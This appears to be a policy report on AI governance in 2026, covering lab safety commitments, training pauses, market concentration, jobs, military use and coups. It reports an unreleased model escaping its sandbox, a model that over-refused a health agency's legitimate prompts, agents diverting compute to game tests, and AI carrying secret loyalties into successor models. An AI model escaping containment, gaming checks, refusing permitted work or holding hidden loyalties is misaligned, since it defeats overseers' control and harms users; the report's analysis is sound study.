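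Anthropic now separates what it promises to do from what it recommends to the industry. It will keep at least its current protections against helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves, but promises only to pursue ambitious research projects on security and other specific goals. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if competitors didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

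In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic commits to doing more in three situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it has to. If just one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

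The promise to use a lead for safety fits the race model well, because in that model the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But the appendix does not require a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation in the model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, though it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

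Anthropic must publish a justification if it thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose much of that risk anyway. The justification must cover what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic also keeps a fixed minimum for its safeguards, whereas OpenAI's clause limits how far its safeguards can fall compared with a rival's.

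### Realism or retreat

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, defends the change partly from experience. He thinks the old policy pushed the company to make its models much harder to jailbreak because that goal was ambitious but achievable, and that the next goals were not achievable. He sees no plausible way to protect models from the best-equipped governments within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He also thinks the old policy gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model had become dangerous, since doing so would trigger requirements they couldn't meet.

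Karnofsky doesn't think a pause by one company would persuade others to stop. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and that the pause might even help them raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that a pause could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He also argues that a company calling for a slowdown is more credible if it is one of the leading developers.

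Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had presented the old policy as a real constraint, and that some people relied on it when deciding where to work. They question the value of a commitment that a company can rewrite as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Some also object to Karnofsky's picture of cautious developers falling behind incautious ones, arguing that a company that keeps up by going just as fast is no longer cautious.

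Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more positively. They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. They prefer the third option, dropping the commitment and explaining why. They still think a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and they worry that others will copy the weaker promises without the new public reports on risk.

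The critics have the better case about how Anthropic presented its promise. The policy stated the exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that the company didn't correct people who thought the commitment was binding. Whether the promise was wise depends on how much a leading developer would lose by pausing, and in February 2026 nobody had much evidence about that.

### OpenAI pauses

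Six months later, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause was partial, and Axios described it as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

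OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slower pace to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The pause was consistent with that promise, which the company had made more than a year earlier, before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it.

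By September, OpenAI wanted other developers to slow down too. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, covered its appeal. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Some staff had resigned, and former researchers were warning publicly about the risks. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Computers that aren't training models can serve customers, so a pause then might have cost the company less than usual.

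OpenAI's second pause, after a research model reached the internet, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company says this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It is unclear how much the pause set OpenAI back, and the company has an interest in emphasising the setback while asking others to accept limits.

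The pauses contradict the strongest version of the claim that no leading developer can realistically stop alone. They are much weaker evidence against Karnofsky's version, because they lasted less than four weeks in total and he was worried about pauses that might last years. Acting alone was also easier to justify in these cases, because OpenAI paused mainly to contain its own models, and it gained that protection whatever its competitors did.

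### A call for shared limits

OpenAI has also looked for a way to make it easier for a developer to hold back. It said in a policy statement that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough" and called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Altman made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council in September. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that he had gone over three proposals the industry had discussed with staff. The article predicted that OpenAI would struggle to pace AI at all, let alone get every leading developer to agree on how.

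Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more definite proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin identifies two principles in the proposal: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

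Developers who share a limit need a common way to measure it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the typical probability (the geometric mean) is one quarter, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

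Perplexity has the advantages of being a single number and not depending on anyone's opinion of an answer. But developers would have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have seen that text in training. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger directly. Two models could predict text equally well while one was much better at hacking, because its developer had trained it further on that task or given it better tools. A limit based on perplexity alone might restrict a fairly harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

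The proposal's larger gaps are political. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. The proposal lacks two of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions for a workable agreement, which are consensus on where to draw the lines and a way to punish those who cross them. The Montreal Protocol had both, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

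Enforcement matters more if Karnofsky is right about the competition. In the two-team example, both teams would accept complete safety if each could be sure the other would too, so a reliable way to check might be enough. But a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that hopes to overtake a leader who has stopped, might refuse even an agreement it could verify. Only someone with power over that company, such as a government, could then hold it to the limit, and governments also compete with one another.

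None of this is evidence that the safeguards don't work. In the race model, a team that chooses complete safety never causes a disaster, so all the danger comes from teams that choose less. That assumption is too generous for the most capable models, since Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. But when a developer leaves out a precaution because a rival might get ahead, the two have failed to coordinate, and a rule that bound them both could still make the precaution work.

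## Economies of scale, market power and jobs

A rule that made every developer equally careful would not change who can afford to build the most capable models, or help a writer whose clients now use a chatbot instead. In both cases, people can be worse off because the models work well.

### Why so few firms build the most capable models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, start from a developer's costs. The developer must buy computing power and data and hire researchers before it has anything to sell. It may then pay a smaller amount to adapt the model to a particular kind of customer. After that, answering each additional question costs very little. This creates economies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as output grows.

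In the invented example below, serving one customer for a year costs $20. The table shows the average cost per customer, including an equal share of the training cost.

| Customers | Training costs $1 billion | Training costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $120 | $1,020 |
| 100 million | $30 | $120 |
| 500 million | $22 | $40 |

To break even, a firm with 10 million customers has to charge each customer $90 more than a firm with 100 million does for the cheaper model, and $900 more for the more expensive one. Vipra and Korinek therefore think the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

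Training costs have risen quickly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes April 2024 estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million at the time, and at about $1 billion for models already in development. He expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

Large firms have other advantages. They can sell one model for many purposes, from planning holidays to checking code. Some already hold huge collections of emails, searches and videos. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster.

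### Competition since 2023

Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to lead and many to compete behind them. When they revised their paper a year later as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the leaders were also competing hard. They counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others in 2023. Users comparing answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models would be expected to prefer OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

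This competition has continued. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. A model that offers the best performance for its price usually keeps that position for only a few months.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the score for language model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper calls this "moderately concentrated", but under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The four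 largest firms still had 81% of the market.

Cheap open-weight models are a large part of the pressure on prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most customers do, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole market.

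Copying AI models may also get cheaper as training leading ones gets more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a scenario for 2030 in which training a leading model costs $18 billion to $38 billion, while the cost of matching the previous generation falls towards $5 million. If that is roughly right, a leader would have only a few months to earn back its money before much cheaper rivals caught up. That would make a monopoly harder to keep, though fewer companies might be willing to pay to train a leading model.

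The forecast of monopoly has not come true for models so far, but it better fits the cloud computing and chips they depend on. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to the supply-chain paper, and anyone who downloads a large open-weight model still needs chips to run it. The OECD cites capital investments of $400 billion by the five largest US technology firms in 2025, and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Korinek and Vipra also point out that many digital platforms went through years of fierce, loss-making competition before one or a few of them came to dominate, so falling prices in 2026 don't rule out the same outcome for AI.

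### What a perfect safeguard would change

Even if every model refused every harmful request and never made a dangerous mistake, training would cost as much as before, and the largest firm would keep its cost advantage. It could still raise prices once its rivals had left the market, or use its profits to influence the officials who regulate it. Safeguards on models therefore cannot prevent these harms, even in principle.

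Vipra and Korinek warn of one economic risk that better safeguards would reduce. If businesses across the economy build on the same model, one error or successful attack could affect all of them at once. But safeguards wouldn't stop the model's owner from cutting off a business that depended on it.

Access control could even add to market power. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to a few companies, including Stripe and Duolingo, which put them ahead of their competitors. The OECD worries that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in fields such as cybersecurity and finance. A programme that gives vetted defenders a powerful hacking model may still be worth having, but however good the reasons for the vetting, the developer is choosing which security firms get an advantage over all the others.

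### Safety rules as a fixed cost

Suppose a law requires $100 million of testing before each release. That adds $10 per customer for a firm with 10 million customers, but 20 cents for a firm with 500 million. Vipra and Korinek argue that such rules can entrench large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. They note that some analysts think the European Union's data protection law helped the biggest technology firms in this way. They also see a risk that regulation requested by the heads of Google and OpenAI will protect those companies from newcomers, whatever the executives intend.

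However, many safeguards are not fixed costs. In the example, a classifier that adds 1% to the cost of serving customers adds 20 cents per customer, whatever the size of the firm. The $100 million of testing is only 1% of a $10 billion training cost, so any newcomer that could afford to train the model could also afford to test it.

The number of developers also kept rising after the European Union's first obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. This is weak evidence that the rules don't harm competition, since even more firms might have entered without them. Neither the argument nor the count measures how safety rules have affected competition.

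Legislators can protect small firms by exempting developers that spend little on training. But if Matsuoka's scenario is right, a firm could match last year's most capable model for a few million dollars and still be exempt. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that firm but also make it pay the full cost of testing. No rule avoids this tradeoff entirely, but a government could reduce the burden by paying for some of the tests.

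Having fewer developers could help or harm safety. Vipra and Korinek point out that a small number are easier to monitor and feel less pressure to rush. But monopoly profits can pay for faster development, and a powerful company can more easily weaken the rules meant for it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best recent evidence on how often AI displaces workers comes from US payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier.

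They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy. The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young workers leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use AI more to support their own work, employment is flat or rising.

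Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. Some other explanations are less likely because the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

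Other studies disagree about how much of a decline there is to explain. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes one that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a US household survey. Another found that job postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, a decline that began months before ChatGPT came out. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites a follow-up analysis that supports AI as a cause. After accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring, that analysis found that the decline for young workers became statistically detectable only in 2024. AI probably explains some of the fall in hiring, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

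### Workers' share of income

Pay and benefits now make up an unusually small share of US income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low. By a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was less than half.

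Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share for nonfarm businesses fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but it had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), for *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the recent productivity gains also predate AI.

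Workers' share of income can fall even when nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. In an invented example, total income grows from 100 to 106 while pay grows from 55 to 56, so workers' share drops from 55% to 52.8%. High profits at companies that sell chips and computing power could have this effect before AI replaced anyone. The record low is therefore poor evidence that AI has had large effects on work, though it doesn't rule them out.

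### Competition among biased models

Some economists and computer scientists think markets could help align AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studies a user who can consult several AI models, none of which is fully aligned with her aims.

In one example, a doctor's AI advisers come from drug companies. Each adviser's scores reflect the benefit to the patient but also favour its own company's drug. Drug A is worth 6 to the patient and drug B is worth 8. Company A's adviser adds 3 to its own drug's score and subtracts 3 from the other's, giving 9 and 5, so it ranks the worse drug higher. Company B's adviser does the same for its drug, giving 3 and 11. The two advisers' scores average 6 and 8, which are the drugs' actual values to the patient.

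Collina and colleagues prove that, in every Nash equilibrium of the game between AI providers, a user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. They assume that some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own, and that each provider fixes its model's behaviour in advance. They also assume that the user knows how each model behaves, and that one honest model could tell her enough to find her best choice.

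This holds because any provider could switch to telling the doctor everything. If none of them wants to switch, each must already be doing at least as well as it would if she knew everything. Since the average of their aims is her aim, she must also be doing at least as well as if she knew everything. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who tries all the models and then picks one, without assuming that an honest model could tell the user everything.

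They also tested whether biases cancel out in practice by giving a language model 100 rewordings of the same instructions and having each version judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination of versions was much closer to the original than any single version. Combinations of models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than individual models did, across a wide range of questions.

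Biases that all providers share don't cancel out. If the best treatment is exercise, no drug company gains from saying so, and no weighting of the companies' advisers will favour it. Similarly, every AI company may want its customers to spend more time with its product. The result also protects only the user, so competition would give a thief better phishing emails and give the firm that replaced its freelance writer better product descriptions.

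### Prices as a check on AI agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, Bank for International Settlements, 25 November 2026) examines whether prices could restrain misaligned agents inside firms. In the model, many identical small firms each hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a score from some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The owner knows this and can't prevent it. The number of workers in the economy is fixed.

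When agents divert capacity to the unauthorised task, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents that pursue profit more reason to do it. Price changes therefore limit the diversion, partly at workers' expense.

Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a disaster more likely, and that the disaster would destroy income at every firm but not affect the agent's score. As the expected loss grows, profit becomes worth less to the agent relative to its score, so it diverts more. This weakens the restraint that prices place on diversion and can create more than one equilibrium. In Pinter's illustration, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. By his formula, the chance of disaster is roughly 14% in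 the first case and 99% in the second.

Those numbers only show what is possible, so Pinter sought more realistic ones by asking AI models from four companies to estimate the main inputs. Their 12 central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster and only one equilibrium. Pinter acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the AI models had already assumed low diversion. In two of the 36 scenarios they supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%.

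A safeguard that stopped agents from diverting capacity would eliminate the harm in this model. Each owner ignores the risk its own agent creates for everyone else. Pinter finds that if all firms spend more on checking their agents, wages rise and partly undo the benefit. If they all instead move a little spending from AI capacity to checking, people can be better off. No firm has enough reason to do this alone, so the harm is a coordination failure, unlike the loss of a writer's job.

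### Who can change the outcome

Developers still make choices that affect markets and jobs. They can offer all business customers the same terms and use common technical standards that make it easy to switch to a rival. They can also design a product to check a junior employee's work instead of doing it for her. The payroll data give some reason to think this design choice affects jobs, although occupations where AI supports people may differ in other ways. But employers decide how many people to keep, and a firm can use a tool built to assist three writers as a reason to keep only one. A developer that refused to sell products that replace workers would probably lose those customers to a cheaper model.

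Competition authorities have more power over concentration. They can block a cloud company from buying a promising developer, or stop it from giving its own models better access to chips. Vipra and Korinek also suggest limiting contracts that stop researchers from joining a rival. If one or two firms came to dominate anyway, Vipra and Korinek would have them regulated somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and equal access. They also want regulators to say clearly which safety agreements between developers are legal, since an agreement to delay a release could otherwise look like collusion.

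Competition law does little for displaced workers. If ten firms sell cheap, excellent writing tools, a writer may be worse off than if one firm sells them at a high price. Help has to come from tax and labour policy. A government could tax AI profits to fund income support, or cut employers' taxes on wages, which make people more expensive relative to software. It could also subsidise first jobs. If the payroll data are a good guide, retraining people who have lost their jobs would miss many of those affected, because employers never hired them.

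## Governments as users and as rivals

Most remedies outside the model, from competition law to income support, need a government that wants to reduce the harm, but sometimes the government is itself the customer. A state can get around a safeguard by buying a similar model from another company, training its own, or ordering the developer to cooperate. A defence ministry that wants to track people or choose targets also often has legal authority to do so, whereas no law entitles a novice to help with a pathogen.

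### Two exceptions in a contract

In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and later got their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public has. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for the two disputed uses.

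Both limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. A monitor in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and didn't oppose them in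 principle, but he said present models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved.

The department's spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military had no interest in it, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The department objected to a supplier having a say in how it used the model. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use separately or have Claude unexpectedly block something. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, later said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

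So the two sides disagreed at least as much about who would interpret the limits as about the limits themselves. This mattered for the purchased records because, if buying them is legal, a promise to obey the law would still allow what Anthropic wanted to forbid.

On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The department then sent new wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with legal language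 that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military up to six months to switch. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. It covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

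### What the other suppliers did

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions as Anthropic's and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

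The Intercept (2026) describes widespread criticism of the deal's vague terms. Within days, OpenAI and the department added terms that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. These changes close much of the gap Amodei had pointed to, but the ban might not cover surveillance the department considers incidental.

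OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI controls and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. It also says the contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. These are advantages over a promise nobody can check. But a classifier still has to distinguish forbidden surveillance from permitted intelligence work, and a request to match two lists of names can look the same in both. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, but the department could then treat OpenAI as it treated Anthropic.

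On 31 August, the Pentagon added models from xAI and OpenAI to its generative AI portal, which already offered Google's (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

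On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised. On that reasoning, a government may treat the mere possibility that a model might be designed to refuse a task as a security risk.

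On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether the use stopped or moved

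Most of the military's work with Claude moved to other models. In March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that it would take more than a month even to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

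Michael also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an incentive to say this, but no public evidence suggests that the department had to give up any important task. The department mainly concluded that it should never again depend on one supplier. That will make the next refusal easier to get around.

That doesn't show that the two forbidden uses moved, because nobody has shown that the department was using Claude for either of them. Most of the work that moved was work Anthropic had been happy to do. The dispute may have reduced the forbidden uses slightly by drawing attention to purchased data just before OpenAI agreed to a clause about it. But another supplier may have no such clause. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns.

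The case is therefore good evidence that one company can't deny a state a general capability that several rivals sell, but it reveals little about what would happen if every company refused. Anthropic's limits were also contractual, so the dispute didn't test a model that itself refuses requests. The closest test came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, as a developer should when a legitimate user needs an answer.

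### Why neither side holds back alone

On 9 January Hegseth made the department's demand for "all lawful uses" a general policy by issuing an AI strategy that requires an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. The strategy also sets a goal of fielding the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. OpenAI similarly justified its deal by saying that potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems.

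On 16 October China's government proposed its own version of this policy, with export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Published open-source technology would be exempt. The commerce ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. However, the draft does not limit what the Chinese state can do with the same models. The American strategy likewise leaves the US military's own use limited only by law.

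Some invented scores show why neither government gains much by holding back on its own. Suppose two rival states each decide whether a person must approve every target. If both require approval, each scores 3. If both drop the requirement, their forces act faster but also make mistakes faster, and each scores 1. If only one drops it, that state scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state scores higher by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Competing AI companies face a similar temptation, but a government can impose a rule on them, while no government can impose one on both states.

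The result depends on the weapons working. If they hit the state's own troops often enough to lower the score for dropping the rule alone to 2, a state would do better to keep the rule as long as its rival did. Amodei's argument about reliability amounts to a claim that the weapons are this unreliable now. If he is right, a developer that makes its model more dependable would reduce the number of accidents but also give both governments a stronger reason to take people out of the decision.

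Rivalry also explains much less of what governments do than they tend to suggest. A state that does not spy on its own citizens gives up little military advantage to a foreign rival, and coded locks on nuclear weapons protect the country that installs them whatever its enemies do. Domestic surveillance depends mainly on domestic politics, and a legislature could restrict it without waiting for China to do the same.

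### Finding hidden nuclear forces

States hide some of their nuclear weapons, usually on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, so that they can strike back after an attack. AI might find these weapons by combining sonar recordings, satellite images and intercepted signals.

Suppose a state has ten hidden launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. If that chance is 50%, the attacker destroys all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If it is 90%, the attacker succeeds 35% of the time, and if it is 99%, the success rate rises to 90%. Better detection therefore makes little difference until the chance of destroying each launcher is already high. A small force has much less of this protection. Britain's deterrent relies on having at least one armed submarine at sea, and when only one is on patrol, a 50% chance of finding and destroying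 it is a 50% chance of destroying the whole hidden force.

This can be dangerous even if no attack happens. A state that fears for its nuclear weapons might build more of them, let local commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its radar shows incoming missiles. The last of these would make a false alarm far more dangerous. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that what adversaries believe about AI could matter as much as what it can do. If so, a convincing rumour that a rival can track submarines could have much the same effect as a working system.

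There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make hidden forces easy to find. Software can only find signals that a sensor has recorded, and seawater blocks radar and most light, so searchers depend largely on sound. Modern submarines are very quiet and the oceans are huge. The defender can also use AI to choose routes or design decoys. An attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at almost the same moment with an untested plan, and one surviving American submarine could still launch up to 20 missiles. The assumption of independence is misleading here too, because a single unexpected countermeasure could hide all ten launchers at once, and few leaders would risk their cities on a calculated 90% chance of success.

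Land-based missiles are a harder case. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already reducing the protection gained by hiding. This seems most plausible for a country like North Korea, which has few launchers and limited ability to stop foreign aircraft and satellites from watching its roads. The danger therefore probably varies widely between pairs of states, and it is smallest where both have many submarines.

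Safeguards on models can do very little about this, because the tracking software would be working as intended. A commercial developer could refuse to sell to navies, but navies own the recordings and can train their own specialised software, which need not resemble a chatbot. An agreement between states could limit things that inspectors can count, such as seabed sensors or ships used for tracking, but software on a classified computer would be far harder to check.

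### Models that refuse to help seize power

Model behaviour might matter most when a leader tries to seize power in his own country. That has always taken many people, and some of them refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough lawmakers got in to vote the decree down within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

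In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could openly build AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that passes to later models it helps train. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone trying to stop it.

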